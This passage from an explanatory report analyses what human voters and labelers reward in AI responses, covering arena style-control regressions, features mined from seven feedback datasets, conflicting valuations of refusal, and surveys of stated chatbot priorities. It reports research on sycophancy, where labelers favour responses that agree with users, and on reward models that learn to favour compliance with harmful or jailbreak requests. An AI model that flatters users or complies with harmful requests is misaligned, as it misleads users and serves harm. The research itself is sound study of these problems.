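| Length | 0.25 | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) |
| List items | 0.03 | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) |
| Headers | 0.02 | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) |
| Bold passages | 0.02 | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.16) |

The intervals are too wide to show that voters stopped caring about bold text and started caring about length between the two stages, although the estimates moved in that direction. A rough calculation from the intervals puts each change at about 1.7 standard errors, which is within the usual range of chance. The four coefficients add up to about 0.7 in each stage, so an answer one standard deviation ahead on every feature had about twice the odds of winning both times. The votes give a more precise estimate of the features' combined value than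 of each feature's share.

### 137,293 French votes

A much larger sample comes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes 137,293 French-language votes from the arena, excluding ties and counting one vote per conversation. Nearly all of these votes involved 116 models with at least 100 battles each.

The researchers measured only the text that voters had seen. Users can keep chatting after they vote, and in 11.2 percent of the battles they did. Complete conversations would therefore have included text written after some of the votes. For each battle, the researchers joined each model's messages up to the vote, counted the tokens in those messages and removed any embedded reasoning that was not part of the final answer.

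The table shows how much a lead of one standard deviation in each feature changes the odds of winning. The first column uses a separate regression for each formatting feature. The second includes all five together, and the third adds length and seven measures of language. Every regression also includes a term for each model's strength.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
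|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

Answers with many bold phrases also tend to be long and to have headers and lists. When bold is the only feature in the regression, omitted-variable bias inflates its coefficient, and the bias shrinks as those other features are added. The estimated value of lists falls by nine-tenths between the first column and the last, and is no longer statistically significant. The third column uses only the 127,092 votes with complete measurements, but this does not explain the drop for bold text, because its figure on those same votes with formatting alone was +20.4 percent.

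The last column removes only the influence of companion features that the researchers measured, so it does not give the true value of each feature either. When features nearly always appear together, few battles show one without the other. The result for length is odd because the joint regression also contains the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which falls automatically as a text grows. A higher ratio goes with 26.3 percent lower odds, so part of the benefit of a longer answer appears under the ratio. Answers usually repeat more of their words as they grow, but the +8.3 percent for length describes an answer that grows without doing so.

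Vocabulary variety, the same ratio computed within a moving window of 50 words, avoids this problem because it has almost no correlation with length (0.05). Its coefficient stayed positive, between +11.7 and +13.3 percent, when Zilinskas and colleagues used a different index of variety, removed common function words or left out capitalized words. Even so, voters may be responding to precise technical terms rather than to a rich vocabulary.

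Controlling for model strength also shrinks the estimated effects of style. Without that control, bold text would appear to raise the odds of winning by 29.1 percent instead of 11.0, and longer sentences by 23.7 percent instead of 2.3. Most of the apparent preference for longer sentences arises because the models that wrote them were preferred for other reasons.

Some of the pooled figures also average over different situations. Code blocks had little overall value in the formatting regression, but they raised the odds by 13.1 percent in coding tasks and lowered them by 6.1 percent in writing tasks. The researchers sorted tasks by keywords and did not check the labels' accuracy. In the joint regression, bold text raised the odds by 15.8 percent when people voted after a single exchange and by only 3.1 percent when they had continued the conversation. Perhaps formatting matters less once a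 user has more evidence to judge by. But users decide for themselves whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

### Why the coefficients are not comparable

The length coefficients correspond to 28 percent higher odds in LMSYS's regression and 8.3 percent in Compar:IA's, but they use different units, so the gap doesn't show that French voters care less about length. LMSYS standardized the relative difference in length, while Zilinskas and colleagues standardized the difference in tokens for Compar:IA. In the Compar:IA regression, a lead of 20 tokens counts the same whether the answers have 40 and 20 tokens or 520 and 500. In LMSYS's, it counts 17 times as much in the first case.

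Even with the same formula, the studies' coefficients are not fully comparable, because a standard deviation depends on which answers were paired. In the first stage of RSI Arena, one assistant had a median answer length of only 61 tokens, while others had medians above 500, so one standard deviation there may be a wider gap than on LMArena. The studies also control for different features and treat ties differently. Counting a tie as half a win pulls the estimated probabilities toward 50 percent and makes the coefficients smaller than dropping ties would.

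In the first stage of RSI Arena, the longer answer won 72 percent of the decisive votes. Its share was 57 percent when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81 percent when it was more than 6.7 times as long. These shares are easier to compare across arenas than results expressed in standard deviations, but they do not separate length from the features that accompany it.

The noise in the votes can differ even within one arena. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry formula predicted. Such versions differ in only a few details, so voters compare them on those details. Style control assumes the same level of noise in every battle. If style differences also count for more between similar models, the style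 coefficients will depend partly on how often an arena pairs such models.

### Length as bias or completeness

Voters may prefer longer answers because length itself impresses them, or because longer answers cover more of what the user asked. Either could produce the same positive coefficient on length if the analysis doesn't measure completeness. An arena should adjust for length in the first case, but in the second the adjustment would remove credit for part of the answers' quality.

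The Compar:IA votes hint that completeness matters. A lead of one standard deviation in length raised the odds of winning by 44.6 percent among shorter answers, but by only 6.3 percent among longer ones. An answer that already covers the question has less to gain from another paragraph, whereas a simple preference for length would not obviously weaken as answers grow. This evidence is not conclusive, because the same number of extra tokens is also easier to notice in a short answer.

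In RSI Arena, the assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came last in the first stage, with a median answer of 61 tokens. By the second stage, its median answer had grown to 508 tokens, and its deficit against a reference model from NVIDIA had shrunk from 207 points to 35. These ratings already include style control. If that adjustment had removed the whole benefit of length, longer answers alone could not have narrowed the gap. Either the answers also improved in other ways, or a single coefficient for length understates how much voters dislike very short answers. Ratings could also improve without longer answers. The assistant trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points with almost no change in length, and the one trained by GPT-6 Astra stayed level with the reference model after its median answer fell from 519 tokens to 305.

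Other evidence suggests that superficial cues influence votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena built into an ordinary chat application, with loading time included in the style regression. Users preferred answers that took longer to load, even after adjustment for length and formatting. Scale AI suspects that people unconsciously take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but adds that an unmeasured feature could explain the result. In Caoui's analysis of LMArena votes, by contrast, users liked reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, less than the models' benchmark scores would predict. He attributes this to their slowness, but this is a conjecture because the LMArena data do not record how long each answer took.

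Caoui treats the coefficient on length as a mixture of a taste for long answers and a taste for complete ones, and lets it vary from user to user. In his main estimates, the average is 0.69 log-odds per standard deviation, but the standard deviation across users is 1.10. Under the normal distribution his model assumes, about a quarter of users would prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar answers. A ranking adjusted with one average coefficient therefore corrects too much for some voters and in the wrong direction for others.

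Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether presentation merely distorts arena votes. If it does, removing its influence should bring an arena's ranking closer to the results of capability benchmarks. Adjusting for all features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and GPT-5.3 rose by 43, but the new ranking did not agree better with the benchmarks. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance. Adjusting for formatting lowered this to 0.703, and the full adjustment lowered it to 0.635. Adjusting for formatting also slightly lowered the correlation with each of the seven benchmarks they examined.

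None of the seven differences from formatting control was statistically clear, because the benchmarks shared only 10 to 38 models with the arena. GPT-5.3 was not among the models matched to the Epoch index. The comparison therefore does not prove that presentation is part of quality, but it removes an easy argument for treating the adjusted ranking as more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. To separate the two explanations, they call for an experiment that changes an answer's formatting but not its content. In 2024, LMSYS announced plans for randomized trials of length and markdown.

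### What the votes leave out

None of these style regressions includes whether an answer was correct. A model's estimated strength captures its average accuracy, but accuracy also varies among the same model's answers. That variation ends up in the noise or in the coefficient of any feature correlated with it, so these studies can't be used to calculate how many extra words make up for a factual error. Correctness would have to be measured separately from the votes, because voters may overlook mistakes, as the crowd workers in Wu and Aji's experiment often did.

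Caoui comes closest to estimating how voters trade length against correctness. He used 85,257 LMArena battles and measured ability by each model's average score on standard benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ten points on this scale were worth 0.34 log-odds, and one standard deviation of length was worth 0.69, so an answer that much longer would make up for a deficit of about 20 benchmark points. But a model's benchmark score is the same for all its answers, whatever their quality. The rate therefore compares a model's general ability with the length of a single reply, and is weak evidence of how voters react to an error in that reply.

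Tone is easier to add, because software can label it from the text. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to emoji and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. LMArena cautions that a positive tone, like length, may go with better answers. Caoui had a language model label the tone of each response. Compared with a neutral tone, a negative tone lowered a response's log-odds of winning by 0.34 and a tentative tone lowered them by 0.22, while a positive tone raised them by only 0.05. Tentative wording may be appropriate when the facts are uncertain but a fault when the question is simple, and the regression cannot distinguish these cases without data on which answers are correct.

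Safety is missing too. LMSYS noted that an analyst could add words typical of refusals as another feature. Its coefficient would probably be negative, since arena users tend to dislike refusals, but it would not show whether a refusal was justified. In RSI Arena, the assistant trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points against the reference model in the style-controlled ratings between the two stages. It also became less safe, as its score on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Visitors may have made too few dangerous requests for their votes to reflect this change.

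The regressions from LMSYS, Compar:IA and RSI Arena describe only what people chose. To compare people with a reward model, an analyst could have the reward model score both answers in every battle and fit the same regression to choices simulated from its scores, as in the worked example. Both regressions would then have the same standard deviations. RSI Arena includes a more limited comparison, in which one of the agents used a reward model to select prompts and versions of its assistant and measured how often the reward model agreed with the human votes. It agreed about as often as a rule that picked the longer answer. This result does not show whether the reward model itself relied on length or made different mistakes equally often.

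## Attributes discovered in seven feedback datasets

Software can count tokens and bold passages, but flattery and caution are harder to measure. To estimate how much labelers value such attributes, researchers must decide which ones to look for, then annotate them in thousands of response pairs. They can write the list of attributes themselves or derive it from the data.

### Attributes chosen in advance

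Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, wrote their own list of 23 attributes, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They applied it to HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of response comparisons. In one half of HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. In the other half, they chose the more harmful one, and the dataset records the less harmful response as preferred. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness half and had GPT-4 compare the responses on each attribute. They coded each attribute as 1, −1 or 0, as in the worked conjoint study, and fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices.

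Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which response was chosen, although an authoritative tone was a better predictor in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped a response win. No attribute moved a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points from 50 percent, a valuation of about 0.24 log-odds.

Agreeing with a user can be flattery, but sometimes the user is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) had an LLM judge rate both how far each response validated the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, labelers preferred the more validating response in 35.5 percent of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in LMArena votes and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset that Meta collected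 in five countries. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in LMArena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. These gaps are not adjusted for other attributes, but they suggest that a single coefficient for agreement averages over very different cases.

Sharma and colleagues' 23 attributes predicted 71.3 percent of choices in pairs held back from the analysis, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. But several of the attributes, such as "well written", "relevant" and "informative", are judgments of quality. A developer who knows that labelers prefer well-written answers still doesn't know what labelers consider good writing. A fixed list also cannot reveal a preference that nobody thought to include.

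### From response pairs to named features

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) derived the attributes from the data instead. They analyzed seven datasets: LMArena, HH-RLHF, Community Alignment, PRISM, Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, PKU-SafeRLHF and the preference data for the Tulu 3 language model. They ran the same three steps separately on each dataset.

The first step finds recurring differences between responses, without using the labelers' choices. An embedding model converts each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and the researchers subtract response B's numbers from response A's. The result describes how the two differ, but its individual numbers have no obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to approximate each difference as a sum:

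e_A − e_B ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Each d is a direction that stays the same for the whole dataset, and each z shows how far a particular pair differs in that direction. z is positive when response A has more of the feature and negative when B does. On average, the network can use only about four of the 32 features per pair and must set the rest to zero. To reconstruct thousands of pairs under this limit, it has to learn directions that recur, such as one response refusing while the other complies.

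In the second step, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in a few words, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then receives only this description and marks which response in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. The researchers repeat this for five candidate descriptions, keep the one with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if the correlation is not statistically significant. About 20 of the 32 features passed in a typical dataset. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way to compress data, only about five passed.

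The third step relates each feature to the labelers' choices:

P(A is chosen) = σ(α + βz + γ × difference in word count)

Movva and colleagues report the result as a change in win rate. This is response A's predicted chance of winning when A has more of the feature, minus its chance when B has more, with the difference in length held fixed. A change of −31 points therefore means that a response with more of the feature beats an otherwise equal one about 34.5 percent of the time, not 19 percent. In log-odds, the valuation is about −0.64. The largest effects in Sharma and colleagues' study, 6 points from an even chance, would be 12 points on this measure.

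This regression includes only one feature at a time, so a feature's estimated effect can include the effects of others that tend to occur with it, as it did for bold text in the French arena votes. When Movva and colleagues put each dataset's ten strongest features into one regression, 47 of 50 across five datasets remained significant. Most of them therefore carry some information of their own, although the sizes of their effects may change. Unlike style control, the regression also has no term for the model that wrote each response, so it may overestimate the effects of features common in better models' answers.

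The descriptions are also only approximate, with an average fidelity of 0.33. On Reddit, a feature described as "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" raised the win rate by 29 points, while one described as "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lowered it by 10. The features must differ in some way that these nearly identical descriptions do not capture. Movva and colleagues recommend treating a description as a starting point and reading the pairs behind it.

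### How much the features explain

To measure how much the features miss, the researchers compared them with a reward model trained on the same choices. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a pair in which A won gets a higher prediction than a pair in which B won, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The last column shows the share of the reward model's improvement over guessing that the features recover.

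| Dataset | AUC of features | AUC of reward model | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67 percent, but it varies widely. A few nameable differences predict votes almost as well as the reward model on LMArena, but they miss most of what it has learned on HH-RLHF. About 70 percent of the HH-RLHF shortfall arises before the autoencoder step, because even the full embeddings reach an AUC of only 0.647. These embeddings represent the responses without the prompt, and adding terms for how the two interact raised the AUC to 0.674. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from not capturing whether an answer is right for the particular question.

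The 67 percent is also not a share of everything labelers value, because the reward model's own average AUC was 0.766. Nobody knows how much of the gap between that and a perfect 1.0 is noise.

Some Community Alignment annotators explained why they chose a response. The method never used these explanations, so they provide a separate check. In a sample of 5,000, an LLM judge found that 60.4 percent of the explanations matched at least one of the four features active in that pair, compared with 33.3 percent for four random inactive features.

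### Attributes that never vary

Movva and colleagues distinguish between measurable and expressed preferences. A preference is measurable if the two responses in a pair sometimes differ in the attribute, and expressed if that difference predicts which one labelers choose. If the two responses in every pair are equally polite, the choices can't show how much labelers value politeness, and collecting more votes on the same kind of pairs would not help.

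In a conjoint experiment, the researcher varies the attributes on purpose. In the imaginary study with 16 versions of every answer, 53 percent of pairs differ in any given attribute. If an attribute differs in only 5 percent of natural pairs, researchers need more than ten times as many pairs to estimate its value with the same precision.

Responses from a language model can vary little even on matters that divide people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The respondents differed widely in whether they preferred answers with traditional or secular values, and in whether they favored security or self-expression. Yet when the researchers drew four responses from the same model, the usual way to create candidates for comparison, the set included a traditional response only 15 percent of the time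 and one that emphasized economic and physical security 30 percent of the time. Asking the model to write four responses at once that represented "diverse values" raised these figures to 60 and 53 percent. The researchers used this approach to build the Community Alignment dataset.

The features that Movva and colleagues found reflect this choice. In Community Alignment, responses differ mainly in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. In PRISM, whose annotators received the same instructions but compared answers from 21 models, responses differ more in style and in whether they engage with the question. Developers can run this check before they pay for labels, because the first two steps do not use them.

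Deliberately varying responses can also produce strange comparisons. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. The examples suggest that annotators were rejecting advice that didn't fit the request, rather than environmentalism itself. For instance, someone who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event was advised to rent or buy second-hand for the planet's sake. The estimate shows how annotators value sustainability when it is irrelevant, much as the conjoint study of politicians measured the effect of gender among many unrealistic candidates. A reward model trained on these choices might penalize the topic even when a user asks about it.

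### Conflicting valuations of refusal

The datasets disagree most seriously about safety. The table lists features that concern refusing or complying, along with each feature's change in win rate and the share of pairs in which it occurs.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena | Is cautious and noncommittal | −21 points | 22% |
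| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Deflects or expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −14 points | 23% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfills a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 points | 27% |
| Tulu 3 | Fulfills requests that violate content guidelines | +10 points | 15% |

LMArena voters penalize refusals, while labelers in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF penalize compliance with harmful requests. These results may be compatible, because a person can dislike refusals in general and still want a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. HH-RLHF labelers also penalize evasive answers.

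Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. In these pairs, one model had correctly refused a toxic request, often for sexual content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the model that complied. But the −31-point figure covers all pairs with the feature, and many of those may involve harmless requests. An LLM judge found explicit refusals in only 8.8 percent of the LMArena data, about half the share of pairs with the feature. According to *EvalTree* (2025), an automated filter flagged 4.72 percent of user requests in Chatbot Arena as toxic, although it probably missed some. The estimate therefore mixes voters' reactions to justified refusals, needless refusals and merely evasive answers.

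Leaving out sexual descriptions lowered the win rate by 14 points, and the effect persisted when the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal. But a feature described as producing explicit content instead of refusing changed the win rate by only 1 point, which complicates the claim that voters want unsafe content for its own sake.

The instructions also differ. LMArena users vote for whichever answer they like, but crowdworkers in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF had to identify the more harmful response, regardless of which one they liked better. Because their recorded preferences partly reflect how well they followed the instructions, taste alone cannot explain the difference in sign.

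An experiment supports the finding that people dislike refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 Americans imagined having either a benign or a malicious reason for a neutrally worded request. The researchers assigned them one of five kinds of response, from a flat refusal to full compliance, and they rated it on several scales. Participants liked full compliance best, whichever motive they imagined. Partial compliance, which gives general information but no actionable details, came second. It lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and similar qualities less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Assigning the responses removes the confounding found in arena votes, but the five kinds also differ in length and detail, so the ratings apply to each kind as a whole rather than to any single attribute. None of the responses contained harmful content, so the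 ratings do not show how people would react to dangerous help.

Zheng and colleagues also had five reward models and GPT-4o score the same kinds of response. Among the alternatives to full compliance, people liked partial compliance best, but the models often ranked it last. The models also disagreed with one another on requests that sounded harmful. Two of the reward models ranked full compliance first regardless of the user's motive, while the others ranked it lower.

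### What pooling does to a reward model

Developers often combine several datasets to train one reward model. Suppose, for illustration, that refusing meant the same thing in LMArena and HH-RLHF. The win rates in the table imply that a refusal beats an otherwise equal rival 34.5 percent of the time in LMArena and 57 percent in HH-RLHF. In an equal mix, it would win about 46 percent of the time, and a reward model that cannot distinguish the sources would learn a valuation of −0.17, a mild dislike of refusals that matches neither group.

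Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a more general result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. When a factor such as the labeler's identity or instructions affects choices but is hidden from the reward model, standard training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the alternatives across all the hidden circumstances. The count reflects how often people prefer a response but not how strongly. In their example, most users of a college admissions chatbot come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for poorer students. The reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that omit the grants, even though the information would help the few who need it far more than it would bother everyone else.

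To test the effect on safety, they trained reward models on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness half, and both together. They then compared the scores each model gave to safe and harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher for 52.4 percent of jailbreaks, the harmlessness model for 3.7 percent, and the combined model for 25.1 percent. On ordinary prompts, the combined model scored the more helpful answer higher 68.2 percent of the time, while the harmlessness model did no better than chance.

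To fix this, the researchers predict a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. A response that is helpful but dangerous gets a wide range because the two halves of the data conflict on how to score it. Ranking responses by the low end of the range cut harmful choices to 13.4 percent in the better version, with 66.2 percent accuracy on helpfulness.

Pooling also hides disagreements between individuals. In Community Alignment, using prose instead of lists lowered a response's win rate by 48 points, the largest effect in that dataset, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of annotators prefer prose.

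### Reversing a thousand votes

Each feature has a value for every pair, so a developer can find the votes behind an unwanted preference. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the LMArena pairs with the strongest refusal feature, then trained a small reward model on the altered data. They tested it on the safety portion of RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. Each safety item contains one response that declines a request and three that comply (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), so random scores would put the refusal first 25 percent of the time.

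The reward model trained on the original votes ranked the refusal first only 8.9 percent of the time, far below chance, which means it had learned to favor compliance. With 1,000 votes reversed, it ranked the refusal first 46.2 percent of the time, and its accuracy on the rest of the benchmark did not change significantly. The leading reward models in Malik and colleagues' evaluation scored much higher, between about 88 and 97 percent.

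The correct answer in every safety item is a refusal, so a reward model that favored all refusals would get a perfect score. The improvement therefore does not show that the model learned to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. To test this, the developer would also need harmless requests where the correct answer complies.

Voters probably did prefer the responses they chose, so a developer who reverses their votes is overruling them because those responses might do harm, rather than correcting a measurement error. Reversing votes can also change a leaderboard. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's ratings with the reversed votes, the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

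### Associations without correctness

Movva and colleagues' estimates are all associations. An answer that refuses may also lecture the user, and the regression cannot show which of the two led labelers to reject it. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what labelers value, or what would happen if a chatbot refused more politely. It matters less for predicting what a reward model will learn, since the model can pick up any feature that correlates with being chosen, whether or not that feature caused the choice.

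Correctness is largely absent from the discovered attributes. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively right answers, such as math and coding questions, because correctness might dominate those choices and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Their results, like the arena regressions, therefore give no trade-off rate between length and errors. Sharma and colleagues did include truthfulness, but GPT-4 judged it from the text alone, so any error it missed counted as truthful.

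## What people say they value and what they reward

An analyst has to choose a human standard before judging whether a reward model departs from human values. That standard can come from Arena votes and labelers' comparisons, which show what people reward after reading responses, or from surveys and choice experiments, which show what people say they want before reading any. The two kinds of evidence often conflict, so a reward model can match one and depart from the other.

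### Choices between described chatbots

Health researchers also use choice-based conjoint, usually calling it a "discrete choice experiment". In *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health* (2025), 957 gynecology patients at a hospital in Hebei, China, chose between two imaginary chatbots or rejected both. The chatbots varied in accuracy, ease of understanding, monthly fee, practical usefulness, main topic and whether they collected background information. A full factorial design would have needed 3,200 versions, so the researchers used 25. They paired one of these with each of the other 24, and each woman judged six pairs plus one repeated pair.

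Unlike a single response, a chatbot can have a price. Each extra yuan on the monthly fee lowered a chatbot's value by 0.095 log-odds, so dividing the other valuations by 0.095 gives the women's willingness to pay in yuan per month.

| Change in the chatbot | Valuation (log-odds) | Willingness to pay per month |
|---|---|---|
| Very practical instead of very impractical information | 1.085 | 11.5 yuan |
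| 100 percent accurate instead of 60 percent | 0.940 | 9.9 yuan |
| Very easy instead of fairly hard to understand | 0.907 | 9.6 yuan |
| Knowledge of diseases instead of gender | 0.751 | 7.9 yuan |
| No collection of background information | 0.080 (not significant) | 0.8 yuan |

At the study's exchange rate, 9.9 yuan is about $1.40. More than half of that value comes from raising accuracy from 60 to 70 percent, which was worth 0.561 log-odds. Going on to 90 percent added only 0.076. The standard errors are about 0.16, so the exact relationship between accuracy and value is uncertain, but a single value per percentage point would probably be misleading.

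The researchers put the cost of the chatbot at 2.5 percent of total importance, against 28 percent for usefulness and 24 percent for accuracy. But they calculated the figure for cost from the effect of a single yuan, and the others from the full range of each attribute. Fees in the study ran from 0 to 20 yuan, a difference that changes the log-odds of choosing a chatbot by 1.9. Measured over that full range, cost is the most important attribute, with about a third of the total. Importance rankings depend on the ranges researchers choose, which is another reason to report trade-off rates.

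*Patient-Centered Communication Preferences in AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots* (Angermayr, Neuendorf and Scherr, 2026) used a best-worst scaling survey to choose the attributes for its experiment. In the survey, 414 Americans saw four attributes at a time and picked the most and least important. An attribute's score is the number of "most important" picks minus the number of "least important" picks, divided by the number of times it appeared. Among eight attributes related to medical information, clear explanations ranked first (0.46) and response length ranked sixth (−0.26).

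In a choice experiment, 268 other people each made eight choices between chatbots described by the two best attributes from each of three groups. They most strongly preferred reflective listening (1.26 log-odds) and an assessment of several symptoms (1.25), followed by direct contact with a health community (1.09), follow-up support (0.87), a detailed explanation (0.83) and a high scope of help (0.62, about half the figure for listening). The chatbots had no fee, so the experiment can't estimate willingness to pay. Angermayr and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents received no definitions of the attributes and may have understood "high scope" in different ways.

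People in both experiments judged chatbots from descriptions, without reading any of their answers. The women in Hebei were told that a chatbot was 100 percent accurate, whereas a labeler has to work out whether an answer is right and may miss errors. The women's valuation of 0.940 measures how much they want accuracy when they can be sure of it. The second experiment left out response length because people had ranked it too low. Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered a much larger American experiment, in which about 5,000 people make ten choices each between descriptions of assistants that differ in performance, fee and provider.

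### Caregivers' priorities before and after reading

In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (2026), 191 American caregivers first rated the importance of eight qualities in a medical chatbot's answers. They could give the same importance rating to no more than three qualities, which forced them to prioritize. Each caregiver then read six GPT-4o answers to questions about children's infections and rated each answer on the same eight qualities and overall.

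The researchers used a single regression to relate overall satisfaction to the eight ratings. Each additional point for usefulness, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of a higher overall rating by 2.53 (the odds ratio).

| Quality | Importance stated before reading | Odds ratio for satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | High for about 50–70% of caregivers | 2.53 |
| Thoroughness | High for about 50–70% | 2.15 |
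| Accuracy | High for over 80% | 1.81 |
| Readability and style | Low for about 25% | 1.75 |
| Credibility | High for over 80% | 1.52 |
| Empathy and warmth | Low for nearly half | 1.48 |
| Clarity | High for about 50–70% | 1.45 |
| Comprehensiveness | High for about 50–70% | 1.05 (not significant) |

Caregivers said accuracy and credibility mattered most, but usefulness best predicted their satisfaction. Its lead over accuracy is uncertain, because the difference is 0.33 log-odds, less than two standard errors. Ratings of usefulness and satisfaction may also measure nearly the same thing, especially when the same person gives both within a minute. The accuracy ratings record only whether an answer seemed correct to the caregiver. Stated priorities and satisfaction differed most clearly on style and warmth, which many caregivers had called unimportant but which were still associated with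 higher satisfaction.

Written comments show why an average can mislead here. Caregivers complained in 120 comments that an answer was too long and in 116 that it lacked detail. The researchers found that "lack of detail" often meant a specific omission, such as when to see a doctor. Caregivers praised warmth in 118 comments, called an answer cold in 77, and called one overly empathetic in 37. They welcomed disclaimers on dosage or serious symptoms but found them patronizing on basic facts. This interaction resembles the one between cautions and errors in the imaginary conjoint study.

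### Nearly 30,000 ratings in PRISM

The caregivers judged attributes by name. PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, records both stated priorities and ratings of AI responses from the same people, so researchers can test whether those priorities also predict reactions to measurable features of the text. Participants first rated the importance of several attributes of AI responses from 0 to 100. They then held up to seven conversations. In each one, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

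*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* analyzes 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people. Its main regression is

rating = conversation + Σ (weight × feature) + model + position on screen + error

The conversation term absorbs everything the answers to one message share, including the topic and how generous the rater is. The weights therefore come only from differences among answers that one person rated side by side. The model term works as it does in style control.

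Software computed twelve features from the text. Seven are meant as proxies for attributes in the survey, and the other five have no counterpart there. The safety proxy, for example, counts caution phrases such as "be careful", and the factual content proxy counts numbers and capitalized words. The table shows the change in rating points associated with an increase of one standard deviation in each feature.

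| Feature of the answer | Matching attribute in the survey | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | 5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | Helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | 1.93 |
| Coherence | Good writing | 1.58 |
| Similarity to the rater's self-description | Reflecting one's values | 0.83 |
| Phrases that mark different viewpoints | Multiple viewpoints | 0.65 |
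| Numbers and capitalized words | Factual content | −0.51 |
| Positive sentiment | None | 0.19 |
| Praise or validation of the user | None | 0.09 |
| Varied vocabulary | Creativity | −0.07 |
| Caution phrases | Safety | 0.05 |

Length had the largest weight, as it did in LMSYS's regression of arena votes. PRISM told the models to stay under 50 words, and the median answer had 57, so an extra sentence may often have added something the rater needed. That could explain why PRISM raters rewarded length while many caregivers complained about it, since only one of the four styles in the caregiver study was meant to be brief. Together, the features left about three-quarters of the variation within conversations unexplained.

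Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier regression on PRISM with other attributes in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*. They found that reasoning and nuance best predicted a high rating, while personal stories lowered it. They did not include length, though well-reasoned answers are usually longer than bare ones.

### Do stated priorities predict the weights?

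In the survey, participants gave safety an average importance of 80.5 out of 100 and factual content 88.7. Yet the proxies for these attributes had weights near or below zero. This comparison of averages is not a fair test, because the two numbers have different units. A better test is whether people who care more about an attribute also reward it more. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* therefore lets each weight vary with the person's stated priority:

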